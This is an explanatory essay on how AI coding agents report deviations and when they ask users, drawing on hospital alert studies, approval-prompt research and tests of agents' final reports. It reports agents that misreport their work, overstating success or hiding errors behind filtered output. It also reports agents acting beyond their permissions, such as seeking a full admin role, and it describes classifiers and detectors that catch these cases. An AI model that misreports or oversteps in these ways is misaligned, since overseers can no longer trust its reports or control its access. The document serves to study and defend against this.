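An agent should ask before taking a step that nobody can reverse, unless the user has already approved it, because reporting a deleted backup doesn't restore it. OpenAI follows this principle in its Codex prompt, which forbids destructive commands without a request or approval and requires the agent to stop and ask if it notices unexpected changes it didn't make. Otherwise, the agent should make reasonable assumptions and not end with a question unless it is truly blocked.

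The other triggers only sometimes call for a question. A security change needs one if somebody could exploit it before the user reads the report, such as when an agent is about to make customer records public. If the agent can't finish the task without breaking a requirement, the user should choose which requirement to give up. An assumption that changes the result is worth a question if a lot of later work depends on it. An assumption about the price of a child's museum ticket doesn't need one, because the agent can quickly redo the sum. Deviations in the lower tiers can always wait for the report.

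An agent can often ask first without interrupting the user by leaving the irreversible step until last, finishing everything else and putting the question in the final report. If the upgrade could have gone ahead without the extra disk space, the payments report might have opened with a request for permission to delete the March backup.

Some tools limit the number of questions an agent can ask. skills.sh allows three per batch, and Spec Kit's clarification command, as documented on Mintlify, allows up to five per session. Questions about project scope or privacy law come first, while those about variable names or log message formats wait. Limits like these work best before the agent starts, when it can see all its questions together. But *Overseeing Agents Without Constant Oversight* notes that many assumptions arise at points nobody could have predicted during planning, and that asking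 about every one would overburden the user.

An agent can't ask about a gap in its instructions that it doesn't notice. To estimate what would have happened if users had answered the questions agents asked in their tests, Huang and colleagues replaced the outcome of each run that contained a question with the same agent's average result under full instructions. By this estimate, answers could have helped agents complete work they had left unfinished, but most violations of the intended rules would have remained. This is probably because an agent with an unclear goal gets stuck and asks, while one with a missing rule carries on.

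Users seem to want some contact during the work. *Hedwig* (Shukla, Feng and Wang, 2026) surveyed 21 software engineers, nearly all with at least eight years of programming experience, about overseeing coding agents. Eleven preferred the agent to check in at key milestones, and only two preferred check-ins only when something risky or unexpected happened, so an agent that contacts its user only when a trigger fires would suit few of them. The paper also cites a study of 48 people in which 81% preferred checkpoints along the way to a single confirmation at the end. A check-in at a milestone, such as the end of planning, gives users a chance to correct the direction of the work, which news of an emergency does not. But the survey was small, and it asked about check-ins, so the engineers might still be happy with a final report that covers only exceptions.

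Commercial agents don't seem to weigh whether a report is worth the interruption. In *Agentic Coding Needs Proactivity, Not Just Autonomy*, Bui and Evangelopoulos (2026) compared five coding agents from GitHub, Google, Anthropic and Cursor. They found no public documentation showing that any of them estimates how disruptive an interruption would be or treats staying silent as a deliberate choice, though the companies may do more than they publish. They propose that an agent should notify the user, ask a question, prepare a draft or stay silent, depending on which has the highest expected benefit after subtracting the disruption to the user. This extends the comparison that Horvitz and colleagues made for email alerts, but Bui and Evangelopoulos haven't yet tested it.

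Interruptions may cost more than they appear to. Bui and Evangelopoulos cite research in which programmers needed 10 to 15 minutes to recover from an interruption while fixing a bug, and 30 to 60 minutes during work on architecture or security. At €60 an hour, each interruption costs between €10 and €60. An agent would still be justified in interrupting to report a deleted backup if waiting meant an expected loss of €150.

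### When programmers see each decision

An agent that asks about more of its decisions might involve the user more, or just teach them to click through the questions. Kasibatla, Pierce and colleagues (2026) found some of both in *Decision-Oriented Programming with Aporia*. Their tool, Aporia, turns design choices into yes-or-no questions, such as whether authors should be able to see who reviewed their papers. It gives arguments for each answer and keeps the user's answers in an editable list beside the code. Fourteen programmers added features to a website for managing academic papers, using Aporia for one 25-minute task and Claude Code for another.

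Participants made about three times as many active decisions with Aporia as with Claude Code. Nine of the 14 said Aporia raised points they hadn't thought of. Afterwards, participants described who could see or do what on the website, without looking at the code. With Aporia, 4.7% of the rules they described contradicted the code, compared with 12.1% for Claude Code. One participant believed that outsiders could see nothing, but anyone could open the papers. Participants did not report a heavier mental workload with either tool.

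The programmers answered most of these questions before the agent wrote the code, so the study doesn't show whether listing the decisions afterwards would have worked as well. Answering a question probably helps people remember the choice better than reading about it. Aporia also wrote tests for each decision, which may have made the code more likely to match what the programmers had asked for.

The problems with the tool are still useful for designing reports. In pilot sessions, too many questions at once overwhelmed people, so Kasibatla and colleagues showed five at a time. They had expected participants to use the tests to check the agent's work, but most didn't always look at them, and one found them too long to inspect in detail. The short list of decisions was the most popular part of the tool. An earlier tool called Pail, which spread similar information across four views, had overloaded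 its users.

Participants didn't always pay attention, even to short questions. One admitted to "just kind of clicking yes" on some of them. Several found questions irrelevant, too detailed or too obvious, which happens when an agent asks without first deciding what matters.

### Who should set the thresholds

The company that builds the agent, the organisation that uses it and the individual user each know something the others don't. The builder can measure how often its agent misses a serious deviation across thousands of tasks, but it doesn't know that a particular shop compares its fees with the bank's. It also has a commercial interest in reports that make the agent look competent. The organisation knows which mistakes would hurt its customers or break its contracts, but may demand long reports mainly to protect itself. The user knows what the work is for and how much time they have,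 but may not bear the loss if partners' software fails.

Shukla and colleagues' coding agent, Hedwig, combines fixed rules with thresholds learned from the user. It scores each proposed action on 13 features, including the size of the change, how much of the project it could affect and how often the user has rejected similar actions. In their demonstration, actions that scored above 0.90 went ahead and appeared only in the summary at the end. Those between 0.20 and 0.90 also went ahead, but Hedwig flagged them for inspection afterwards. It stopped and asked the user about actions that scored below 0.20. Users can add hard limits, such as a ban on changing a certain folder, which the software enforces regardless of the model's output.

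The comparison with Claude Code shows why enforcement matters. Shukla and colleagues gave each system two small tasks involving 11 file changes in all, and a language model judged that a cautious developer would want to approve four of them. Hedwig, after training on an invented history of that developer's decisions, asked about all four and two others. Claude Code had written instructions to ask about such changes, but it asked about two and made the other two without asking, although the instructions explicitly covered them. For another invented developer, who was happy to let the agent work alone, Hedwig asked four unnecessary questions and Claude Code asked none. This was one run with no real users, but a threshold that exists only in the agent's instructions is clearly not safe.

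Learned thresholds also have weaknesses. Hedwig treats a history of approvals as evidence that the user needs to see less, but someone who clicks "yes" without thinking produces the same history as someone who checks every change. In the demonstration, the feature whose weight grew most was the model's confidence in its own proposals, so an overconfident agent could gain more freedom. Hedwig also doesn't yet account for whether an action is reversible, so enough approvals for tidying up files might make the agent less likely to ask before deleting one that nobody can recover, unless a hard limit prevents the deletion.

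A sensible division would let the builder set the triggers, because they concern harms that most users want to hear about and that often fall on other people. The organisation could add its own, such as any change to the amounts customers pay. The user could then decide how much of the second tier to see, and the agent could learn this preference from their behaviour, since a mistake there does less harm. Some users will also want to switch off a trigger, for example on a test server where they delete databases every day. They should have to name the action and the place, so that a general request for shorter reports doesn't also hide a deleted backup.

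## What happened when other systems ranked or cut their warnings

Hospitals, browser makers and software companies have had to decide how many warnings to show people who are busy with something else, and some recorded what happened. Hospitals have the most evidence, mainly about alerts that appear when a doctor prescribes two medicines that may be harmful together. Nearly all of this evidence measures how people responded to warnings, and researchers know much less about whether ranking or removing warnings prevented harm.

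### Drug-interaction alerts in hospitals

When a doctor enters a prescription, hospital software checks it against the patient's other medicines and shows an alert if it interacts with any of them. The doctor can accept the alert, usually by changing or cancelling the order, or override it and carry on. *Exploring Alert Fatigue, Mitigation Strategies, and Enhancing Drug-Drug Interaction Alert Acceptance* (O'Sullivan, Starkey and Pirmohamed, 2025), a preprint that has not been peer reviewed, covers 44 studies and reports an average override rate of 79.8%, with rates in individual studies ranging from 55.4% to 95.7%.

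Many overrides are correct. *Drug interaction alerts in older primary care patients* found that only one alert in eleven justified doing something before the patient's next regular visit. The others were irrelevant to the patient or concerned problems doctors were already dealing with. In the studies that O'Sullivan and colleagues reviewed, the share of overrides judged inappropriate ranged from 3.2% to more than 90%, so we can infer little about what doctors miss from an override rate alone. An overridden alert may also still have an effect, since "will monitor" was among the most common reasons doctors gave for overriding, and some of them presumably did monitor the patient.

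Doctors often override alerts even when they are labelled severe. At a large teaching hospital, prescribers overrode 88.2% of 38,409 alerts classed as "very severe", according to *Overall performance of a drug–drug interaction clinical decision support system*. Almost half of these alerts were for one combination of two kinds of blood thinner. The software also looked for interactions over too long a period and ignored facts about the patient, such as heart readings. When pharmacists reviewed overrides, they recommended a change in only 3.2% of cases. Doctors had good reason to dismiss many of the alerts in the top tier, and a really dangerous combination would have looked much like the rest.

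### Ranking alerts by severity

*Tiering drug-drug interaction alerts by severity increases compliance rates* (Paterno, Maviglia and colleagues, 2009), the best-known test of tiers, compared two American teaching hospitals between February 2004 and February 2005. Both hospitals used the same service to detect interactions, but only one displayed alerts differently by severity. Its most severe alerts were hard stops, so a doctor had to cancel the new order or stop the older medicine to continue. For middle-tier alerts, the doctor had to drop one of the medicines or give a reason for the override. The mildest alerts were informational and required no response.

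Across 71,350 alerts, doctors accepted 29% at the hospital with tiers and 10% at the hospital without them. For the most severe alerts, they accepted 100% and 34%. Doctors could not refuse the most severe alerts at the tiered hospital, so the 100% shows only that the hard stop worked. It also covers very few cases, since the top tier held just 0.2% of alerts, according to Patient Safety Solutions' *Patient Safety Tip of the Week*.

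The middle tier is more informative because doctors could still override those alerts. They accepted 29% of them, compared with 10% of equally severe alerts at the other hospital. A slide presenting the results, *Tiered Inpatient DDI Acceptance Rates*, suggests that doctors who were interrupted less often were less tired of alerts. That may be right, but the hospitals also had different staff and ordering software, and having to give a reason may discourage overrides regardless of how many alerts doctors see. The study didn't assign doctors to one display or the other, so it can't separate these explanations.

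At a Shanghai eye, ear, nose and throat hospital, the effect of prescription warnings depended heavily on what the software made the doctor do. *Effectiveness of the Prospective Prescription Review System in Reducing Irrational Prescriptions* (Tang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) analysed 123,914 prescriptions that the hospital's software flagged during 2024 for problems such as a wrong dose or a medicine that didn't fit the diagnosis.

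| Level | What the doctor had to do | Prescriptions flagged | Share stopped |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reminder | Nothing | 52,146 | 0.99% |
| Warning | Revise the prescription or give a reason | 68,341 | 54.2% |
| Mandatory | Revise the prescription | 3,427 | 96.91% |

The levels contained different problems, and the hospital had no untiered group for comparison, so the table doesn't show what would happen to a given problem if it changed level. Doctors may have ignored reminders because most of them concerned trivial matters. Still, of the three levels, a reminder is the most like a line in a final report, because the user can read it and do nothing. Reminders stopped about one prescription in a hundred. Other hospitals have had more success with passive alerts, which don't demand a response. *The Effect of Computerized Alerts on Prescribing and Patient Outcomes* (Bell, Khimji and colleagues,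 2025) reviewed 69 studies of prescribing alerts. Four of them used passive alerts, and all four reported better prescribing.

Severity labels can also lead people to override more warnings, the opposite of what designers want. When van der Sijs studied drug alerts in the Netherlands, adding a level of seriousness to the text left doctors "better informed but increased overriding". Some of those overrides may have been reasonable, since a doctor who learns that an interaction is minor can sensibly ignore it, just as a user can skip the line about file names. A designer therefore can't tell from a rise or fall in overrides whether the labels helped.

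### Turning off a whole class of alerts

In January 2014, Johns Hopkins Bayview Medical Center in Baltimore stopped showing drug interaction alerts of intermediate severity and kept the severe ones. *The Effect of Eliminating Intermediate Severity Drug-Drug Interaction Alerts* (2019) compares the five months before the change with the five months after. The share of medication orders that produced any alert fell from 25.6% to 16.0%. Doctors cancelled 7.4% of the orders that produced an alert, up from 5.3%.

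For orders with a single alert, the researchers could tell which kind of alert the doctor was responding to. Interaction alerts on these orders fell from 19,217 to 4,461, and the acceptance rate rose from 2.1% to 3.9%. Removing the intermediate alerts could have caused this rise even if doctors paid no more attention than before. Suppose they had always accepted 3.9% of severe alerts, and the first period also had 4,461 of those. Then 175 of the 398 alerts they accepted in that period were severe, and the other 223 came from 14,756 intermediate alerts, a rate of 1.5%. The researchers couldn't rule out this explanation, because their records for the first period didn't separate the two levels.

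Anyone who shortens an agent's reports could be misled in the same way. Dropping the kinds of item that users act on least always raises the share of items they act on, even if they read the rest no more carefully. On the same assumption, the cut also removed 223 alerts that had led a doctor to cancel an order. The study doesn't show whether any of those cancellations protected a patient.

The hospital didn't change the rules for other kinds of alerts, so they provide a cleaner test. If clutter had been distracting doctors, they should have accepted more of these alerts once most of the interaction alerts were gone. They accepted 7.7% of warnings about duplicate medicines before and after the cut, and acceptance of allergy warnings fell from 21.4% to 17.9%. Earlier attempts elsewhere to reduce alerts also had inconsistent results. The cut at Bayview may have been too small to change habits,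 since about one order in six still set off an alert, and the alerts still appeared only when the doctor was trying to sign all the orders from a session.

Other Bayview data gives some support to the idea of dilution. An order could set off as many as 21 alerts, and the software showed them all in one window, in the same font and colour. That makes the window the nearest hospital equivalent to an agent's report that lists everything. Before the change, doctors cancelled 5.8% of orders with one alert. The published totals imply that they cancelled only about 4% of orders with several, although the paper doesn't make this calculation. After the change, the figures were 8.0% and about 5%.

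More warnings on an order should, if anything, give a doctor more reason to cancel it. But a patient who sets off several alerts is probably taking many medicines and may have fewer alternatives, and the two groups of orders also had different mixtures of alerts. *Analyzing the impact of pharmacogenomics-guided nonsteroidal anti-inflammatory drug alerts in clinical practice* found a similar pattern in alerts about painkillers, where each additional alert made an override more likely. Many of those alerts concerned a drug the patient had already taken without trouble, so doctors may have been tired of the alerts or may have already known that the patient tolerated the drug.

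### Whether patients came to less harm

None of these comparisons of tiered or reduced warnings measured harm to patients. Paterno and colleagues counted accepted alerts, the Shanghai hospital counted stopped prescriptions, and the Bayview researchers list the lack of patient outcomes as a limitation of their study. Only five of the 44 studies that O'Sullivan and colleagues reviewed assessed clinical outcomes.

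Drug interaction alerts have a clearer effect on prescribing than on patient harm. *Effect of electronic drug-drug interaction alerts on patient and clinician outcomes* (Holbrook, Silva and colleagues, 2025) combined eight studies that compared alerts with no alerts, covering 43,413 patients. Alerts roughly doubled the odds that a prescriber made the intended change, but the odds of the harmful interaction fell by only 14%. The confidence interval ran from a 44% fall to a 34% rise, so the alerts could have had a useful benefit, no effect or caused some harm.

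Bell and colleagues reached a more favourable conclusion, finding that seven of the ten studies that looked at patients reported a benefit. The reviews don't contradict each other, because Bell and colleagues included many kinds of prescribing alert and counted studies with good results, while Holbrook and colleagues looked only at interaction alerts and pooled the size of the effects. Neither review tests whether a tiered system protects patients better than an untiered one, so citing hospitals as proof that tiers prevent harm goes beyond the evidence.

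### Browser warnings and automated code checkers

*Alice in Warningland* (Akhawe and Felt, 2013) analysed how users responded to more than 25 million security warnings in Chrome and Firefox. Users clicked through about a quarter of Chrome's warnings about malicious software and fraudulent sites, and about a tenth of Firefox's. They clicked through about 70% of Chrome's warnings about a site's security certificate, which vouches for its identity, and a third of Firefox's.

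So people don't routinely ignore warnings. They were far more likely to heed a warning about malicious software than one about a certificate. A certificate warning often means only that the site's owner has set something up badly. The two browsers also differed in design and in who used them, so we can't attribute the gap between them to any single feature. As with most hospital alerts, the records track clicks, not whether anyone lost money or data.

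People pay less attention to a warning when it is repeated, even if it is worth reading. Anderson, Kirwan and colleagues (2015), in *How polymorphic warnings reduce habituation in the brain*, scanned people's brains while they looked at security warnings. The response in areas that process images fell as the same warning was repeated, but it fell less when the warning's appearance kept changing. These scans measured how the brain processes an image, which is only indirect evidence of whether people will act on a warning.

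Google limited its code warnings according to whether developers found them useful. Its Tricorder system ran automated checks on code and showed the results as comments while colleagues reviewed a change. *Tricorder* (Sadowski, van Gogh and colleagues, 2015) describes a link beside each comment that developers could click to say it wasn't useful. Google counted a comment as a false alarm if developers didn't think it worth acting on, even if it was technically correct, and expected fewer than about 10% of each check's comments to be false alarms. When a check went over the limit, its writers had to improve it, and Google could switch it off in the meantime.

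This puts the burden on whoever wants to add a warning, whereas in most hospitals it falls on the doctors who receive them. But the limit depends on feedback, and a developer who ignores a comment may not bother to click. The limit also doesn't show which bugs got through because a check was off.

### Approval prompts in coding agents

By default, the coding agent Claude Code used to ask for approval before running a command or changing a file. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* describes the resulting "approval fatigue", in which people stop paying close attention to what they approve.

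*From Delegation to Action Approval* (Wu, Wermke and colleagues, 2026) surveyed 203 developers who use coding agents. When asked about seven types of action, 64% said they often approved at least one without close review. The share was 21% for reading passwords or other sensitive files and 36% for connecting to the internet or outside tools. Developers who carefully reviewed most or all of the agent's code were only slightly less likely than the others to often approve some action without close review (61% compared with 67%), and the difference could easily be chance.

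Developers who knew about the risks weren't more careful about approvals either. Of those who knew of a security or privacy incident or a worrying practice involving agents, 70% often approved something without close review, compared with 43% of those who didn't. The gap remained after Wu and colleagues controlled for how long and how often people had used agents. These developers may have watched the agent's output instead, but the survey can't confirm this.

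Respondents described their own habits, and the sample wasn't meant to represent all developers. Approving a harmless command at a glance is also sensible. The most relevant result for report design may be that only 20% of respondents logged or audited the agent's actions. If someone approves an action without reading the request and never checks a record of it later, the final report is their last chance to learn about it.

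According to Anthropic usage data reported in The Decoder's *AI agents are thriving in software development but barely exist anywhere else*, new users of Claude Code let the agent run with full automatic approval in about 20% of sessions, while users with around 750 sessions did so in more than 40%. Experienced users also interrupted the agent more often, in about 9% of work steps compared with 5% for new users. Anthropic interprets this to mean that people stop approving each step and instead intervene when something goes wrong.

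Anthropic's own text, in The Greek Courier's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026), notes that the product asked for manual approval by default, so part of the increase may just be users adjusting the settings to their taste. People who dislike handing over control may also stop using the product long before their 750th session. An interruption shows that the user was watching at that moment, but not how many problems the user missed.

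In August 2026 Anthropic began replacing these prompts for most individual and team subscribers with "auto mode", in which a separate classifier checks each action. The classifier blocks actions that are irreversible, destructive or aimed outside the user's own environment, and allows the rest. These categories closely resemble the triggers for an agent's report. In one case at Anthropic, an agent that had to set up read-only access to billing records tried to use a role with full administrative control, and the classifier blocked the attempt.

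Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) defends the new default with an experiment on 1,053 paid testers. Partway through a coding session, the researchers replaced the text of one permission prompt with a clearly dangerous command. Testers refused 13.6% of these commands, while auto mode's classifier blocked 89% of them. The published counts imply that testers caught only six commands the classifier missed, and that 110 got past both. Testers refused about 17% early in a session and about 5% after 50 or more prompts.

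The testers worked in an artificial environment where destroying a database had no consequences for them, so their refusal rate is probably lower than that of people protecting their own work. The fall from 17% to 5% looks like fatigue, though the testers who reached 50 prompts may have clicked fastest from the start. Anthropic also has a commercial interest in the result. Even so, the gap between 13.6% and 89% is too large for these problems to explain entirely. Anthropic doesn't claim that the classifier is enough on its own, and still advises users to review high-stakes changes to live systems themselves.

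Anthropic also compared real sessions that its safety systems had flagged. Serious harm that the user hadn't explicitly asked for occurred in 6.3% of the sessions with manual approval and 2.4% of those in auto mode. This comparison comes closer to measuring harm than most of the hospital studies, but a model graded the sessions, and users chose their own mode, so those who chose manual approval may have been doing riskier work.

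### What carries over to a final report

Alerts and prompts arrive one at a time, usually before anything has happened, while a final report arrives once, after the work is finished. So the hard stop, hospitals' strongest measure, has no direct equivalent for steps the agent has already taken. But many deviations do no harm until the user takes a further step. In the payments example, the tool could hold the upgrade until the user chose whether to keep the field name `amount_minor` or restore `amount`. The Shanghai figures suggest that requiring a choice would work much better than adding a line the user can skip, but if the tool required one for every item, users would soon start clicking through them.

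Fatigue builds up over many warnings, whereas dilution, whose effect the payments example quantified, happens within a single message. Most of the evidence from hospitals and approval prompts concerns fatigue. That evidence applies to an agent's reports as a series, since someone who receives five a day will have seen 50 within two weeks. If the top tier of every report mentions a harmless new software package, the user may learn to skip that tier, as doctors learned to dismiss the alert about two blood thinners. Nobody seems to have tested whether attention recovers in the hours between reports. The nearest evidence on dilution is the Bayview window with several alerts, and it is only suggestive.

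Hospitals and code checkers also know their categories in advance. Google runs the same check thousands of times, so it can find out whether developers dislike it. The agent's rounding rule may appear in one report and never again, so past responses can't show whether this user would care about it. But triggers such as a new package, a wider permission or a deleted file do recur. The company that builds an agent could count how often users act after each kind of report, and narrow the definition of any trigger that users nearly always ignore.

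A fixed limit like Google's would be a mistake for the most serious triggers. Suppose users act on only one in fifty reports of a deleted file, but save an average of €2,000 when they do. Each report is then worth €40 on average, far more than the €1 cost of a one-minute check. Builders applying a 10% limit would still switch the trigger off, because 98% of its reports lead to nothing. They should first try to make the trigger more accurate, and should weigh how much users save as well as how often they act.

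Reporting new items each time may also help, because the brain scans suggest that people tire more slowly of warnings that change. A line about half-cents doesn't look like last week's line about a deleted backup. Agents can easily lose this advantage by using the same stock phrases in every report. The order of a report should probably stay the same so that readers know where to look, but each line should name the particular file, amount or customer affected.

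The plan that a coding agent shows its user before starting work is the message in these studies most like a final report. It arrives once, covers several decisions together and has new content each time. Anthropic found that users rejected 39% of plans but only 3% of permission prompts. This is partly because most commands are safe and a plan contains more to disagree with. Changing a plan also takes little time, while rejecting finished work may waste an hour. But the same people who approve one command after another do reject longer documents that describe choices they care about, so their habits with prompts are a poor guide to how they would treat a well-made report.

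## How selective reports fail and how to test them

Users can reject a plan that states a choice they dislike, but they can't object to a deviation that the final report leaves out. Someone other than the user therefore has to find out what an agent's reports omit. The table lists six failures to look for, with invented examples based mostly on the payments upgrade.

| Failure | Example | Check that reveals it |
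|---|---|---|
| The agent doesn't know that it deviated | It breaks a rule that the shop recorded only in a private document | Someone who knows the rules inspects the work |
| The agent rates its own deviation as minor | The deleted backup is among the "30 other choices" | Compare the agent's full sorted list with a list made by someone else |
| Small items add up to a large change | Five upgrades each widen a token slightly | Compare the permissions before the first upgrade and after the last |
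| A vague phrase covers a serious item | "Updated access settings" | Ask someone who has read only the report what changed |
| Silence looks like a clean result | The report doesn't mention the partner tests | Ask the same reader which checks the agent ran |
| Flags multiply until users skip them | Every report warns about a harmless package | Track the share of flags that users act on |

### False claims and omissions

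An agent's report can contain factual errors as well as omissions. Yang and colleagues checked 435 reports, each from a different randomly chosen coding session, and found at least one false or unsupported claim in 162 of them (37%). Of those, 100 contained at least two. The researchers counted only claims that they could check against the agent's records, so the true share may be higher.

A separate set contained 339 claims that users had challenged and agents had then admitted were wrong or unsupported. In 235 of these (69%), the agent had overstated its success. One agent reported "Done" after merging some changes, passing 225 tests and uploading the result. It had done all of that, but it had uploaded the work to the wrong copy of the project, so the copy the user cared about hadn't changed. Because this set contains only errors that a user noticed and the agent admitted, the 69% may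 not hold for errors that nobody caught.

Dealing with a disputed claim took an average of 4.3 user turns and 12.7 minutes of recorded agent time. The medians were three turns and 5.6 minutes, so a few long disputes account for much of the average. The times exclude the time users spent reading and thinking between messages. They also can't include the harm from false claims that nobody challenged, which may well be greater.

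Yang and colleagues built a tool called FaithDetector, based on the model GPT-6 Astra, that compares each claim in a report with the agent's earlier records. It caught 87% of the false or unsupported claims in the sampled reports, and 91% of its alarms were correct. When the researchers simply asked the same model to find unfaithful claims, it caught 60%, and 79% of its alarms were correct. A company could run such a tool before each report reaches the user, but it would still miss about one false or unsupported claim in eight. So far, the researchers have tested it only on sessions from the same collection they used to identify the patterns it looks for.

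FaithDetector checks the sentences in a report for support in the record, so it isn't designed to find omissions. The three-line payments report, which leaves out the skipped partner tests, would pass a check for false claims. A check for omissions has to start from each deviation in the record and look for it in the report.

The two faults can occur together. One agent had to replace text boxes on a web page with drop-down lists. It updated one form and reported "All changes are in place", although other controls on the page still used text boxes. Changing the sentence to "I updated the form" would remove the false claim, but the user still wouldn't learn that the other controls needed work.

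### Deviations the agent doesn't know about

As with the missing rules in *AM-Bench*, an agent can't flag a breach of a company decision it has never seen. *Context-Augmented Code Generation* (Dillon and Varanasi, 2026) tested Claude Code on eight tasks in a web application built for the study, with a set of invented decisions by the application's owners. One decision, which the code didn't mention, was to put new features behind a feature flag, a switch that lets a company turn a feature on for some customers and not others. When asked for a page of notification settings, Claude Code built one without the switch. The researchers scored the code, not what the agent reported about it.

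A true report can make such a breach harder to find. In another task, the user asked for a way to delete many records at once, with the deletions logged. Claude Code logged them with an existing project function whose output didn't match the format of the company's compliance reports. "All deletions are logged" would have been accurate, but it would have reassured the person who needed to know about the mismatch.

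The study's headline result needs more caution. Claude Code alone earned 19 of 41 points (46%) for following the owners' decisions, compared with 39 (95%) when it used Brief, a product that looks up such decisions. Both authors work for the company that makes Brief, and they designed the tasks to create a gap. The set-up with Brief also wrote a specification first, got advice during the work and had a time limit of 30 minutes instead of five. Only two of the decisions could not be seen in the code at all, and each came up in a single task. The paper's own breakdown shows that Claude Code alone broke three of the decisions it could see in the code at least once, although the paper claims it followed all of them.

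The best an agent can do about rules it hasn't seen is to name the sources it worked from. If it writes "I followed the rules in the project files but had no access to your design decisions", the user knows where a breach might be.

Agents can also misreport their work when they have a full record of it. *Plans They Abandon, Reports They Author* compared agents' final reports with their stated plans and with logs of what they did. In general, the reports were no closer to the plans than to the logs. But the further the work departed from the plan, the more the report tended to resemble the plan. Users may therefore be worst informed when the agent has deviated most. The comparison is rough because it used only six broad types of action, such as reading and writing.

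A tester can ask the agent directly about a deviation missing from its report, but the answer isn't always reliable. Wang, Wang and Wu (2026), in *The Unreliable Progress Bar*, required models to label their replies with the stage a task had reached. Some models left the label out, but named the right stage 98% of the time when asked separately. Others labelled an unfinished task as complete and repeated the error in response to all 820 follow-up questions. A direct question therefore helps when a model has failed to mention something it could work out, but not when it has misjudged the situation.

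### Serious items that look minor

If the agent can describe the deviation when asked, the fault probably lies in how it chose what to report. The tester can ask for its full sorted list to see whether it classed the deleted backup as a minor choice. To check whether the agent is lenient towards its own work, the tester can give a fresh session the same trace, labelled as another agent's work, and compare the ratings.

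Users seldom complain that agents rate their own work too generously. Of the 6,623 failures that Mittal and colleagues found in Reddit posts, only 33 were of this kind. But users usually see only the report that follows from the rating, so they may not recognise a generous rating as the cause of a failure.

Judging deviations one at a time also hides their combined effect, which is why auditors add up small errors. An agent's small deviations can add up over many reports. Suppose five upgrades in a row each give an access token permission to read one more folder, and each report counts the change among its minor items. No single report is badly wrong, but after the fifth upgrade the token can read every customer's records.

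Missing information accumulates within a single task too. Xu and colleagues checked coding agents' reports at four points during each task. At the first point, the agent's record held an average of 9.4 facts that a reader couldn't recover from its reports. At the last point, it held 22.3, of which 18.9 dated from earlier stages. Most of these facts are probably harmless, but a user who joins late or returns after a break has more to catch up on than they can tell from the latest report.

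Reports often mention a fact too vaguely to be useful. Two people reviewed 195 facts that readers couldn't recover from the reports. After weighting the sample, Xu and colleagues estimated that the reports mentioned 55% to 59% of such facts without enough detail and omitted 34% to 42%. One report referred to a "fake psql" test, but the agent had written two test scripts with different purposes. A model that read the full record could explain what each script did, but a model that read only the report could not.

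A tester who searches each report for any mention of a deviation will pass reports that are too vague. A better test is to ask someone who has read only the report what changed and what they would do about it. "Updated access settings" would fail this test, because the reader couldn't tell that the token can now issue refunds.

### Silence and unnecessary flags

In one of Yang and colleagues' cases, an agent filtered a code checker's output to show only lines containing the word "Checked". The remaining line gave the number of files and showed that the checker had applied no fixes. The agent reported "All clean", but a later check found a formatting error. The agent had treated the absence of reported errors as a good result, even though its filter removed the lines where errors would have appeared.

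Users can misread an omission in a final report. If the report doesn't mention deletions, the agent may have deleted nothing or may have failed to report what it deleted. Requiring a line for each type of event the agent must report, such as "Files deleted: none", removes this ambiguity. If the agent did delete files, that line is a false claim, which software can detect by checking the command log.

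Fixed lines are useful only if agents reliably write them. Wang and colleagues tested this with nine models on scripted scheduling and customer-support tasks. They required a marker on the final reply, or else a status sentence or a machine-readable label at each stage.

| Required report | Correct when due | With a reminder | Correct at the end of the task |
|---|---|---|---|
| Marker on the final reply | 99.0% | 99.7% | 99.0% |
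| Status sentence at each stage | 43.7% | 50.2% | 100.0% |
| Machine-readable label at each stage | 57.4% | 61.0% | 97.8% |

At the end of a task, models nearly always delivered whatever the researchers required. Earlier in the task, they often left the report out or took the next action instead, and only 43.7% of their machine-readable labels were correct. A reminder helped only slightly. An agent is therefore more likely to list its deviations at the end, if required to, than to note each one as it happens. The software should keep a running record for the agent to consult when it writes the final report.

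These results don't show that the list would be complete, since adding a marker is much easier than recognising a serious deviation. Reports made at the end of a task can also be less reliable than those made midway. In a separate test on customer-service conversations, GPT-6 Astra always named the stage correctly midway through the work, once the researchers had set aside a formatting problem. After the task was complete, it was correct only 48% of the time, and its errors described finished work as unfinished.

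Models also make reports that nobody needs. In another of the scripted tests, the model had already reported that the task was complete, and the user only thanked it. No further report was due, but seven of the nine models repeated the label at least 90% of the time. A rule that requires an agent to flag every deletion could similarly produce needless warnings about temporary files.

### How to plant deviations

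Complaints are a poor substitute for a test, because users can't complain about omissions they never discover. Mittal and colleagues' 23 kinds of failure include false accounts of what an agent did (10% of the failures on Reddit) and work outside the task (7.5%), but none is specifically about a true report that leaves something out. Users who discover an omission probably complain about the unreported deviation itself. Users' memories aren't reliable either. When the researchers asked 73 experienced users to recall a failure, only 36 described a specific one. The number of participants who had experienced a kind of failure was also unrelated to how often it appeared on Reddit.

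A company can instead plant deviations that it knows about and see what happens to them:

1. Arrange runs so that each contains at least one known, material deviation.
2. Decide which deviations are material before reading any report.
3. Measure the share of planted deviations that the agent flags, and the share of all its flags that are material.
4. Inspect a sample of the items it left out.
5. Give the reports to readers and record whether they act on the flags.

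The most realistic way to test whether an agent reports its deviations is to set a task in which it is likely to deviate by itself, for example by giving it a nearly full disk or withholding a password that a test needs. Telling it to delete a backup wouldn't work, because it would then be following instructions. The agent won't deviate in every run, so the tester should count only the runs in which it does.

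Changing a tool gives testers more control. For example, they could make a formatting command also rename a public field, to test whether the agent notices the side effect. The quickest method is to insert an action into the trace just before the agent writes its report. But the agent didn't choose that action, so it may judge it more harshly than one of its own, and the test would then overstate how well the agent reports its own actions.

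The people who decide what is material should know the project and use only information available to the agent at the time. They should also decide before anyone opens the reports, because a confident report could influence them. Wang and colleagues worked out the correct label from the state of the task before they looked at the model's reply.

Software can do part of the scoring. Besides unmentioned destructive commands, the test in *Low-Cost Assays for Measuring Model Behavior Across Vendors and Releases* counts agents that claim tests passed without running any, and those that edit files and then report almost nothing. Harder judgements may need a person or another model, but models can be too lenient. *Plans They Abandon, Reports They Author* used a human reader to check a model's verdicts on 99 claims about agents' work. The model had accepted 37 of the 63 claims that the reader found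 unsupported, so the paper draws no conclusions from the model's verdicts.

Testers can also check a scoring program by giving it blank reports and reports with every answer reversed, as Wang and colleagues did. If these reports still score well, the program is faulty.

### An invented test with 200 runs

Suppose a company runs its agent 200 times on software upgrades. In each run, the company plants one serious deviation among 39 immaterial ones. Across all the runs, the agent flags 500 items, including 170 of the 200 planted deviations.

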